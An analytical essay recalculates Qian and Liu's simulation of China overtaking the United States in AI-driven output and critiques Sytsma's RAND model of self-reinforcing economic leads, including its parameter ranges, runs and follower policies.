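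In the second chart, China's output rises substantially when its AI efficiency increases from 483 to 688. This increase makes China's AI produce 42% more than it otherwise would, about twenty times the effect of the extra agents. The third chart applies both changes at once, and Qian and Liu report that output rises far more than with either change alone. They call this a "resonance effect", in which extra agents and better technology increase each other's effect. The two changes do multiply each other in the equation, but together they raise AI's output by about 46%, compared with 44% to 45% if their separate effects are added. Nearly all of the rise in the third chart therefore comes from the change in AI efficiency.

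Qian and Liu conclude that China may gradually narrow the gap in output and "under certain conditions, even surpass" the United States, but they don't give a year or say exactly which conditions are necessary. They add that the results depend on the model's design and their assumptions about its inputs, and that technological breakthroughs, industrial policy and geopolitics remain highly uncertain. The model leaves out the spread of technology between countries and the responses of governments, and they suggest adding both in later work.

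## Which assumptions make China overtake in that simulation?

In Model 4, China overtakes the United States within twenty years if its AI becomes as efficient as American AI and AI also uses the same share of capital in both countries. Faster growth in the number of agents adds very little. Qian and Liu show their overtaking scenarios only as charts, so we calculated the figures below by putting their inputs into the Model 4 equation, with workers and capital fixed at 2019 levels.

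### The overtaking scenarios recalculated

The table gives output in year 20, in trillions of dollars. "Faster agents" means China's yearly gain in agents rises gradually from 5 million to about 6 million. "Equal efficiency" means China's AI efficiency has risen from 483 to 688, the American level.

| AI's share of capital (China / US) | Change for China | China | United States | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
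| 15% / 15% | None | 20.8 | 21.3 | US by 3% |
| 15% / 15% | Faster agents | 21.0 | 21.3 | US by 1% |
| 15% / 15% | Equal efficiency | 26.0 | 21.3 | China by 22% |
| 15% / 15% | Both | 26.4 | 21.3 | China by 24% |
| 5% / 15% | None | 16.7 | 21.3 | US by 28% |
| 5% / 15% | Faster agents | 16.8 | 21.3 | US by 27% |
| 5% / 15% | Equal efficiency | 20.0 | 21.3 | US by 7% |
| 5% / 15% | Both | 20.2 | 21.3 | US by 5% |

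(Stopping in year 19 lowers each total by 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the order the same.)

The assumption about AI efficiency matters most. In the first row, people produce $8.4 trillion of China's output and AI produces $12.3 trillion. If China's AI were as efficient as the leader's, the AI output would be multiplied by 688/483, which adds $5.2 trillion. Assuming faster agents adds less than $0.3 trillion.

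China needs only a small part of the gain in efficiency to overtake. With 15% of capital going to AI in both countries, it catches up with the United States in year 20 at an AI efficiency of about 505, roughly a tenth of the way from 483 to 688. On Qian and Liu's fitted curve, China overtakes between years 4 and 5.

The comparison slightly favors efficiency over deployment, because the assumed changes are 42% for efficiency and only 4% for agents. To gain as much from agents alone, China would have to add about 15 million a year from the start, well above Qian and Liu's plausible range of 3 to 10 million. With the American schedule unchanged, adding 3 million a year takes China to $19.6 trillion, 6 million produces a tie, and 10 million takes it to $23.4 trillion. (Their printed formula for the number of agents, read literally, applies the final year's gain to all twenty years, which gives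 the same tie.) The acceleration therefore adds little, but the yearly gain it starts from could determine which country finishes ahead.

China would eventually overtake even without these changes if the first row's schedules continued past year 20. It would move ahead in year 29, or in about year 23 with faster agents, again because AI makes up a larger share of its economy (59% by year 20, against 31% in the United States). Qian and Liu's statement that China might surpass the United States "over the medium to long term" is therefore true of their equation, but their twenty-year run ends before that happens.

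The lower half of the table uses the capital shares in the paper's own list of inputs. If 5% of China's capital goes to AI, China stays behind even with both changes. This result is also fragile, since a share of about 6.3% would be enough for a tie.

Assuming that AI has the same share of capital in both countries favours China, because its capital stock is larger. A 15% share gives Chinese AI $14.9 trillion of capital and American AI $10.4 trillion. However, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that private AI investment in 2024 was much higher in the United States, at $109.1 billion, than in China, at $9.3 billion. The best defence of equal shares is that these figures leave out state spending and cover a single year, while the model's AI capital could include any factory or office that AI runs. Equal shares also make it easier to see the effect of the other inputs. But they are not a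 forecast, and China does not overtake in the paper's own scenarios without them.

### Most of the catch-up happens before the first year

American GDP was 48% larger than China's in 2019, but the simulation with equal shares starts with an American lead of only 14%, which is about two thirds smaller in log terms.

China overtakes in the simulation because Qian and Liu change the inputs after calculating AI efficiency. They calculate it with 100 million agents in each country and 10% of capital going to AI, then run the simulation with the same efficiencies but with 149.5 million agents in China, 44.5 million in the United States and 15% of capital. As a result, AI's output rises from $5.9 trillion to $8.5 trillion in China and falls from $6.4 trillion to $4.6 trillion in the United States.

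Suppose the efficiencies are instead set so that year 0 reproduces 2019 GDP. China then grows from $14.6 trillion to $17.3 trillion in twenty years and the United States from $21.5 trillion to $24.4 trillion, which only reduces the American lead from 48% to 41%. Raising China's AI efficiency by 42%, as in the equal-efficiency scenario, takes it to $21.0 trillion, still well behind. To overtake, China would need a rise of about 81%. (Full equality would still put China ahead, but on this calibration American AI starts out almost three times as efficient, so Chinese AI would have to improve far more than in the paper.)

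Giving both countries the same round number of AI agents in 2019 is reasonable for the calibration, because nobody knows how many either had and equal numbers avoid building in a difference without evidence. But that doesn't justify changing the numbers afterwards without refitting the efficiencies, and doing so favours China more than almost anything else in the simulation.

### Crediting unexplained growth to AI

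The simulation credits all unexplained growth from 2010 to 2019 to AI. As a result, it attributes about 41% of China's output in 2019 and 30% of America's to AI, years before chatbots were widely used. This assumption favours China because every later improvement in AI affects a larger share of its economy than of America's.

A good part of this comes from inflation left in the GDP figures. In the calibration, American GDP rises by 43% between 2010 and 2019, but the rise after inflation was 23%, according to *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for United States* from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED). Chinese GDP rises by 136% in the calibration, while official growth rates imply about 90% after inflation. With these lower figures, AI's share of output in 2019 falls to about 26% in China and 18% in the United States.

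Refitting the efficiencies to the lower growth figures removes nearly all of the lead China has when the two countries are equally efficient. With 15% of capital going to AI in both countries, China reaches $18.4 trillion in year 20 and the United States $21.2 trillion. With equal efficiency, China reaches $21.4 trillion and leads by 1%, compared with 22% under the original calibration.

With another estimate of Chinese growth, AI would explain almost none of it. FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*, which uses the same release of the Penn World Table (an international database of national accounts) as the paper's capital figures, shows growth of 47.5%. In the paper's equation, the increase in China's capital stock alone accounts for growth of 47%. The calibration would still attribute about 5% of output to AI, but only because it first assumes that people have a tenth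 less capital to work with.

Even the growth that remains after inflation has many causes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a note in FRED's *Total Factor Productivity for Manufacturing*, lists better technology, larger scale, a more skilled workforce and better management among them. *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential*, by Brandt, Litwack and colleagues, points to improvements within industries and to the movement of resources between industries and between types of owner. The calibration also uses the 2019 workforce figure for 2010, so it counts Americans who found jobs after the 2008 recession as AI too.

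Economists disagree on whether China's unexplained growth was positive. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China* shows productivity rising 25% between 2010 and 2019. The East is Read's *Harry X. Wu warns declining Total Factor Productivity drags down China's economy* cites Eswar Prasad's much lower estimate of about 1% a year over the decade before 2023. It also reports Wu's view that productivity has been falling since the global financial crisis. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States* shows US productivity rising only 2.5% between 2010 and 2019.

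If all the productivity growth in FRED's two series came from AI, Chinese AI would have produced about $2.9 trillion in 2019 and American AI about $0.5 trillion. Because the calibration assumes equal numbers of agents, Chinese AI would then look several times as efficient as American AI. That is hard to believe, and suggests that unexplained productivity growth can't measure AI efficiency. At best, it sets an upper limit on AI's contribution. Using it is still defensible, because any model that treats AI as a separate producer needs a starting value, and no national statistics recorded AI's output in 2019.

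### Counting people as agents

The starting numbers of agents are counts of AI users, and the counting method differs between the countries. The percentage used for the Chinese count comes from a survey of only 1,363 people, according to Qian and Liu's earlier paper.

Counting agents by the same method in both countries would reduce China's advantage. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports estimates, based partly on software use on Windows devices, that 26.3% of working-age adults in the United States and 15.4% in China use AI tools. Applying these percentages to the paper's workforce figures gives about 42 million agents in the United States and 119 million in China. If both numbers grow at the same percentage rate as before, the United States finishes with $21.1 trillion and China with $19.2 trillion, so the American lead is 10%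 instead of 3%. With equal efficiency, China would still finish ahead, at $23.8 trillion.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, which uses the same kind of Microsoft data as these estimates, says that coverage of parts of China is limited and that its estimates are less certain there. The American figure is also rising. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts it at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which would mean about 50 million agents.

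Model 4 also counts AI users twice, once as workers and again as agents that produce by themselves. China's 149.5 million users remain in its workforce of 770 million. The 44.5 million American users are counted twice as well, but China gains more because it has more users. If each user has roughly one AI assistant, the number of users is a fair estimate of the number of agents in Models 2 and 3, where AI helps people, but it is a much less convincing estimate in Model 4, where the agents are supposed to work without people.

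### Robots as a guide to software agents

Qian and Liu justify faster growth in China's agents with figures on industrial robots. This choice favours China, which has a huge manufacturing sector and installs far more robots than any other country. There is little reason to expect the number of software agents to grow at the same rate as the number of robots, because an agent can be a copy of a program on a rented server, while a robot needs a factory and somebody to install it.

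Later figures partly support the curves. The Chinese curve gives about 332,000 new robots for 2024, but the actual number was 295,000, up 7% on the year before, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). The American curve gives about 36,300 for 2025. *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports 38,000, a rise of 11% where the curve has installations slowing down. IFR also estimates that China installed about ten times as many robots as the United States in 2025, which would be roughly 380,000, close to the Chinese curve's 372,000.

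The best argument for using robots is that, unlike software agents, they are counted the same way in both countries. Qian and Liu also assume a milder acceleration than the robot data would have allowed. In their simulation the yearly gain in agents rises by only 20% in twenty years, whereas the Chinese robot curve rises about fivefold between 2014 and 2023.

### A curve through two points

Two test-score gaps are too few to determine the shape of the curve for China's AI efficiency. Many other curves also fit those points, including some that level off well before parity.

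The exact shape of the efficiency curve affects when China overtakes more than whether it does. If China's AI efficiency stopped rising at 665, its 2024 value, its output would still reach $25.4 trillion in year 20. At 565, its 2023 value, output would reach $22.8 trillion. Both figures are ahead of the United States, so the overtaking result does not depend on the last few points of convergence, which is a fair defence of the curve.

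China's overtaking does depend on treating test scores as economic efficiency, and the choice of test changes the answer. Qian and Liu also cite Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one there by 9.3%. Qian and Liu's formula turns that lead into an AI efficiency of about 629 for China. The four tests they use for the curve give 565 for the end of 2023, only weeks earlier.

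The curve also joins two different kinds of measurement. Its starting value comes from unexplained GDP growth before 2020, and its later values come from language models' test scores, so the fall from 42% to 3.4% doesn't show that a single gap closed. Combining the two measures favours China by turning better test scores into a 42% rise in the output of all Chinese AI.

### What the simulation holds still

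American AI efficiency stays at 688 for all twenty years, while China's rises to that level. If China stopped at 688 and American AI kept improving, the United States would need gains of about 2.7% a year to draw level by year 20. Leaving out American progress therefore favours China. But China could still overtake if both countries improved. With 15% of capital going to AI in each, a 10% rise in AI efficiency on both sides would put China narrowly ahead in year 20, even though the efficiency gap had not closed. The best reason for fixing the American value is that it isolates the effect of catching up, but it also means the simulation cannot represent a race in which the leader keeps improving.

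Holding capital fixed favors the United States. According to FRED, China's capital stock grew by 35% between 2019 and 2023. Adding that growth to the equal-shares run raises China's output in year 20 from $20.8 trillion to $23.5 trillion. If American capital grew for the same four years at its average rate in the 2010s, the United States would reach only $21.8 trillion, so China would overtake without more agents or better AI. Qian and Liu can defend holding capital fixed as a way to isolate the effect of AI, but a forecast of total output would have to include the rest of the economy's growth.

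The equation does not include compute, so China can add 100 million agents in the simulation without needing more chips. This omission favours whichever country is shorter of chips, which on most accounts is China. If compute is instead counted indirectly, as part of AI's capital or as a reason for China's lower AI efficiency, then raising that efficiency to 688 also assumes that any chip shortage has ended.

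## When does an early lead grow instead of shrinking?

In Qian and Liu's simulation, higher output never leads to more agents or better AI. Sytsma's RAND report focuses on that link, examining whether a temporary lead in AI fades, as leads in earlier technologies did, or whether the extra output from the lead can fund its growth.

A decisive economic advantage is a lead that drives its own growth until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. Whether a lead qualifies depends on whether it keeps growing, not on its size, so even a small one can. Sytsma adapted the term from Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for world domination. The economic version concerns only income, not whether a rich leader could or would force its will on others.

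### Three linked gaps

The model follows three log gaps between a leader and a follower. Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI supplies it. Δz is the gap in deployment, and Δh is the gap in hardware. Each has an equation for its change per year:

dΔx/dt = φ + λ_x × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ × Δx + λ_z × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

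dΔh/dt = ψ + μ × Δy + λ_h × Δh

Δy is the gap in income per head. The other symbols are:

- φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, a push from outside the model that lasts for a set number of months and then fades.
- λ_x, λ_z and λ_h describe what each gap does by itself. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years through copying and catch-up. A positive value means that the gap feeds itself, which Sytsma allows only for technology.
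- β is learning from deployment. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it.
- ρ is the response of deployment to quality. Better and cheaper systems find more uses.
- τ is a brake that comes on when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead.
- μ is the rate at which an income lead turns into a hardware lead.

The "min" in the technology equation means that learning comes only from systems that are running. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can support, the hardware shortfall limits how much it learns.

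In a model that treats the gaps separately, capability can converge while income diverges. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it appeared to match the best American models at a much lower cost. Sytsma argues that this kind of efficiency gain can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

### How fast capital follows

The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and offices:

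Δy = 0.3 × Δκ + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz)

Δκ is the gap in capital per head, and 0.3 is capital's share of income. If hardware limits deployment, Δh replaces Δz.

With fast adjustment, investors in each country add capital until its return falls to its cost. If capital costs the same in both countries, the capital gap and the income gap both equal Δx + Δz. A leader whose technology and deployment together make its labour 49% more productive (a log gap of 0.4) therefore has 49% more income per head. Sytsma treats fast adjustment as an upper limit on how quickly a country can scale up and does not claim that rival blocs share a capital market.

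With slow adjustment, capital grows out of savings, and its gap follows the income gap with a delay:

dΔκ/dt = δ × (Δy − Δκ)

Here δ, the rate at which capital wears out, is 7% to 12% a year. If the same leader starts with no extra capital, its income is only 32% higher at first. At a δ of 10%, the leader takes about ten years to accumulate half of the missing capital, and by then its income lead is about 40%. This delay gives the follower more time, but as long as hardware is plentiful, slow capital accumulation cannot make a growing lead shrink, because neither the technology gap nor the deployment gap depends on income.

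### How two fading leads can grow together

Suppose that the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Two equations then matter:

dΔx/dt = λ_x × Δx + β × Δz

dΔz/dt = ρ × Δx + λ_z × Δz

Let both λs be negative, so that each lead would disappear by itself. Now imagine holding the deployment lead at a fixed size D. The technology lead settles where learning exactly replaces what fades away, at D × β / (−λ_x). A technology lead of that size can in turn support a deployment lead of

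D × (β × ρ) / (λ_x × λ_z)

If the fraction is greater than 1, the loop returns a bigger deployment lead than it started with, and both leads grow. The condition for a growing lead is therefore

β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

For an early lead to grow, learning from deployment multiplied by the response of deployment to quality must exceed the product of the two decay rates. Once the leads change at the same rate g, g satisfies (g − λ_x) × (g − λ_z) = β × ρ.

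In one example, the leader starts 22% ahead in both technology and deployment, and capital adjusts fast. Each lead fades at a rate of 0.2 a year, which halves it in about three and a half years, so the product of the two decay rates is 0.04.

| β and ρ (each) | β × ρ | Change in the log gaps per year | Leader's income ÷ follower's: start | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −10% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
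| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | +10% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 19 |

In all three rows, each lead would shrink at the same rate on its own, and only the links between the leads differ. In the last row, the income ratio doubles in the first ten years and then rises more than sixfold in the next ten. The equations make the logarithm of the ratio grow exponentially, so the ratio grows faster than exponentially. With an ordinary difference in growth rates, it would rise much more slowly.

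A positive λ_x makes the lead grow however weak the links are, because λ_x × λ_z is then negative and β × ρ, which can't be negative, always exceeds it. Sytsma calls every such case an "intelligence explosion", meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, but the growth can be very slow. At a λ_x of 0.01, the log gap in technology would take about 70 years to double without help from deployment.

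### When income buys hardware

The deployment lead in the last row can't grow like that for long. If hardware leads also fade at a rate of 0.2 and μ is 0.05, the hardware lead tends towards only a third of the deployment lead. Eventually the leader runs short of chips, data centres or electricity, and its effective deployment lead shrinks to its hardware lead.

Another loop then takes over, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income. With fast capital the income gap is now Δx + Δh, and putting that into the hardware equation gives

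dΔh/dt = μ × Δx + (λ_h + μ) × Δh

This has the same form as the deployment equation did, with μ in place of ρ and λ_h + μ in place of λ_z. When technology leads fade by themselves, the condition for a growing lead becomes

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

In the example, β × μ is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, and the right side is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. The lead that was growing at 10% a year now shrinks at 5% a year. Raising β to 0.7 makes it grow again, but the log gap takes about fifty years to double. With a β of 0.9 and a μ of 0.1, the lead grows at 15% a year.

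Those last values come from a scenario that Sytsma built to show that a leader can pull away without self-reinforcing AI progress. In another scenario, called the "stable gap", only scarce hardware keeps the lead from growing. The lead would grow at 13% a year if hardware were plentiful, but with scarce hardware it shrinks at about 2% a year and would take more than thirty years to halve.

Hardware shortages therefore hold back a leader in this model more often than they protect one. Sytsma calls this protection a moat, because the follower can't afford to build what the leader's income pays for.

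The range for μ may be too low. Sytsma sets it at 0.003 to 0.1 based on shares of GDP, from today's spending on cloud computing up to something like wartime mobilisation, but μ is not a share of GDP. If both countries spent the same share of income on hardware, the reasoning behind the slow-capital equation would put μ at roughly the rate at which hardware wears out, which is 0.2 if chips last five years. A μ of 0.2 is twice the top of Sytsma's range and would favour the leader.

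### Four thousand runs

Sytsma's 4,000 runs each cover twenty years. There are 500 runs for each pairing of a head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) with one of two speeds of capital adjustment. Every value in a parameter's range is equally likely. During the head start, outside advantages widen each gap by 0 to 1 log units a year. At 0.5, the leader's technology would be 65% better after a year, and at 1, a two-year head start would make it about seven times as good.

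| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | How quickly research becomes obsolete; estimates of AI automating its own research |
| λ_z, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λ_h, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | No data; chosen to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one |
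| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending on AI infrastructure as a share of GDP |

The smartphone figures in this evidence measure how fast people took up a new product, not how fast one country lost its lead over another.

The outcomes at year 20 were as follows:

| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
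| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

About half of the runs (2,024) reached the 100-fold gap. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader finished only about 30% richer on average. Very few runs ended in between, and lowering the threshold to 50-fold raises the share of runs that reach it by only about one percentage point. This is because growth is faster than exponential, so a ratio that reaches 50 usually reaches 100 soon afterwards.

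A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the lead grows. In the equations, once the head start has faded, doubling all the gaps also doubles every change in them. A bigger lead therefore reaches any given size earlier but has the same tendency to grow or shrink.

Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ_x. Another 80 came from the hardware loop, and only two came from the loop between technology and deployment with hardware plentiful throughout. Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the 100-fold gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it, though some runs took only three years.

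The technology–deployment loop is rare because hardware rarely stays plentiful while the lead grows. Sytsma attributes the rarity to the narrow conditions the loop needs, but the growth condition, β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z, holds for about 86% of draws from the table's ranges with a negative λ_x. Once hardware runs short, only about 47% of the same draws produce a growing lead, usually a slow one.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

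The 96% figure depends more on the chosen parameter ranges than on how AI works. The range for λ_x makes AI progress self-reinforcing in 62.5% of draws, and the lead grows in all of them. Sytsma acknowledges that the positive part of the λ_x range has no historical precedent.

The share of runs that converge can also be calculated without a simulation. Putting the parameter ranges into the stability condition for scarce hardware gives about 20%, almost exactly the share in the 4,000 runs. If the range for λ_x ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, the same calculation would give 40%, and if it ended at zero, 53%.

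The share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap depends strongly on whether λ_x is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive value, and 1,942 of those, or about 78%, reached the gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who gives self-reinforcing progress (a positive λ_x) a 10% chance, and accepts the rest of the model, should expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases instead of half.

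The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma takes a published estimate that AI software improves fast enough to double its effective computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If AI takes over AI research, this might happen four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

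0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The result is a difference between two growth rates. It tells us how much the log gap would widen each year, so it belongs with φ, the constant push in the technology equation. Sytsma uses it for λ_x, which multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the log gap is 1, meaning that the leader is 2.7 times ahead. Below that, the model's technology gap widens more slowly than the estimate implies, and above it, faster and faster. (A steady push of 0.53 a year would still create a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years, so the estimate is alarming either way.)

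In robustness checks, Sytsma varied capital's share of income, the depreciation rate and the 100-fold threshold, and changed key numbers in the illustrative scenarios by 20%, all with little effect. These checks don't narrow the range for λ_x, which matters more than any of the values Sytsma changed.

RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) describes this use of models, exploratory modelling, as computer experiments that help people reason about very uncertain systems, and notes that people often confuse it with prediction. Sytsma also warns in the report against reading the results as forecasts. But in a shorter summary, Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", citing the 40% to 60% of runs that reach the threshold. That share can't support the claim, because nearly all of those runs include the assumption that has no precedent.

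### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma took the runs that reached the 100-fold gap and restarted them from the point when the leader's income first exceeded five times the follower's. The follower then adopted one of two policies for the rest of the twenty years. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's AI research and restricts its chips and infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, strengthens the hardware brake τ by 40%, and lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λ_z by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

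The table gives the share of runs in which the policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20:

| AI progress | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-reinforcing | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

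The policies fail against self-reinforcing progress partly because their assumed effects are small. Even strong denial lowers λ_x by only 0.06, while positive values of λ_x run up to 0.50, so a draw of 0.25 stays far above zero whatever the follower does. A policy that could halve λ_x would perform much better in the model, but Sytsma has no evidence for how much any real policy would change it.

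The successes also need some caution, because keeping the gap below 100-fold until year 20 may only mean that it gets that wide later. In the scenario above where the log gap grows at 15% a year, the gap takes about seven years to widen from fivefold to 100-fold without intervention. Medium denial reduces the growth rate to between 5% and 6% a year, and the same widening then takes about nineteen years. The run counts as a success even though the lead is still growing.

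Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence for this is strongest when progress is self-reinforcing. Strong denial then succeeds about 25% of the time if it starts early enough, compared with 12% if it starts at the fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing progress, strength matters at least as much as timing, since strong denial succeeds about equally often across a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. Early action also has a built-in advantage in a linear model, because the gap has further to grow before it reaches 100-fold.

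In the model, the policies have no downside for the follower, and the leader doesn't retaliate. They also reverse the present situation, in which the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips. A follower would need similar control over the leader's supplies, which the model assumes it has.

### If AI cannot replace every worker

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Effective labour per person is 1 + ηa, where a is the number of AI workers per human worker and η is how much work each AI worker does compared with a human. Sytsma lets η range from 1 to 16, reasoning that AI can work about four times as many hours and might be up to four times as efficient. In the model, people therefore never become a bottleneck, and a country can keep raising output by adding more AI.

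This is stronger than most economists assume. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, interprets the evidence on robots and other automation as pointing to limited substitution between machines and labour. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and workers still receive 45% of income. That doesn't contradict Sytsma, whose twenty years describe competition in artificial general intelligence rather than the AI of a particular year, but it suggests that the model may not apply for some time.

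Sytsma replies to this objection in an appendix that replaces the sum 1 + ηa with

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily AI and people can replace each other, and is infinite when they are perfect substitutes. Sytsma finds that when substitution is imperfect, a deployment lead raises income less while people still do much of the work, but that this dampening disappears as AI comes to dominate. Imperfect substitution would therefore change the path to decisive advantage without ruling it out.

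The reply works if σ is above 1. Suppose AI does ten times as much work as people in the follower's economy and a hundred times as much in the leader's. With perfect substitution, the leader has 9.2 times as much effective labour per person. If σ is 2, it has 7 times as much. But if σ is 0.5, so that AI and people need each other, the leader has only 9% more. The dampening then gets stronger as AI spreads, because human work limits how much AI can add. Sytsma's appendix doesn't examine this possibility, but other economists take it seriously. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which the elasticity between tasks is below 1 and slowly improving human labour holds back growth even as AI automates both production and research.

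The bottleneck may also move instead of disappearing. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital becomes the new limit once AI can broadly replace human thinking. Sytsma's slow-capital runs partly include that limit, while the fast-capital runs leave it out.

A low elasticity would weaken the feedback loops through deployment and income, but it would not change a positive λ_x. In the model, technology multiplies both human and AI labour, so a self-reinforcing technology lead still raises the leader's income. Sytsma acknowledges that this is a simplification, since better AI need not raise human productivity to the same degree.

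### Parameters that never change

The parameters also stay the same for twenty years, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma accepts in another appendix that they would probably change. Learning from deployment might strengthen as AI improves and produces more valuable data, which would help the leader. A rich leader might also attract skilled immigrants. But copying might speed up when the gap is large, which would help the follower. The model also omits explicit trade and third countries, and a leader that sells AI products to the follower could make both richer.

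The assumed speed of copying matters most for the 100-fold results, which are also the model's most dramatic. When λ_x is negative, catch-up in the model strengthens in proportion to the logarithm of the gap, whereas in the older Nelson–Phelps equation it strengthens in proportion to the gap itself. The two rules nearly agree when the follower is close behind, but at a 100-fold gap the Nelson–Phelps rule gives about 21 times as much catch-up. Nobody knows whether a follower could copy that fast.

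Sytsma notes that if catching up intensified as the gap widened, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit would settle at a "very large, but finite" gap. The size of that gap depends on how much catching up intensifies. In the earlier example, where the log gaps grow at 10% a year, the leader's income levels off at about 55 times the follower's if each decay rate rises by 0.05 for every unit of log gap, and at about 7 times if each rises by 0.1.

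## Can a follower that deploys AI faster overtake in a feedback model?

In Sytsma's RAND model, the follower can't overtake for any parameter values within their ranges, because the leader starts with every advantage and the equations can't make a gap negative. If the follower instead starts far enough ahead in deployment, the same equations let it overtake, first in income and then in technology. But most of that result disappears when a hardware shortage limits the follower as well as the leader.

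### Why no gap can turn negative

Before the leader's technology lead could become the follower's, the gap would have to pass through zero. At zero, the part of the equation that makes a lead fade or feed itself drops out, because it is a fixed share of the gap. That leaves only the following terms for the change per year:

- Technology: φ + β × min(Δz, Δh)
- Deployment: ξ + ρ × Δx
- Hardware: ψ + μ × Δy

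The hardware brake is also absent from the second line, because it acts only when the deployment lead exceeds the hardware lead. None of these terms is negative as long as the other gaps aren't. So the first gap to reach zero either stays there or goes back up, and since the same holds for every gap, none of them can be the first to turn negative. (With slow capital there is a fourth gap, in capital per head, which behaves in the same way.)

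Ecologists use the same mathematics for animals that move between habitats. An empty habitat can gain animals but has none to lose, so its population can't fall below zero. *Sufficient condition for dispersal-induced growth on dynamic networks* (Benaim, Lobry and colleagues, 2024) gives an elementary proof of this. The proof first makes every link between habitats slightly positive, which rules out a population of exactly zero, and then lets the added amounts shrink to zero.

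In Sytsma's model, if Δx, Δz, Δh and Δκ all start at or above zero, φ, ξ and ψ are never negative, and β, ρ, μ and τ are at least zero, then all four gaps always stay at or above zero. This holds whatever the signs of the λs. *Monotone Control Systems* also gives the converse for linear equations, that only systems without negative links have this property. *Global Stabilization of a Class of Partially Known Positive Systems* extends the result to a class of non-linear equations, provided that nothing pushes a gap below zero when all the gaps are at zero.

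Sytsma's inputs meet all these conditions, since none of the ranges for these parameters goes below zero and the follower's policies only reduce β, ρ and μ without changing their signs. Even the strongest policy can therefore, at most, bring the follower close to parity. Sytsma suggests extending the model so that copying is faster at large gaps, but this wouldn't change the result, because copying also stops at parity.

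The exercise did not cover overtaking. Sytsma's diagrams of how technology and deployment evolve show only the quadrant in which the leader is ahead in both, because, Sytsma explains, the report is about leaders and followers. The absence of overtaking in 4,000 runs is therefore no evidence about whether it could happen.

In Gan's model the gap can cross zero because the follower also does research. With ν for the leader's speed, a for the speed of the follower's own research and δ for the rate of diffusion, the capability gap G follows

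dG/dt = ν − a − δ × G

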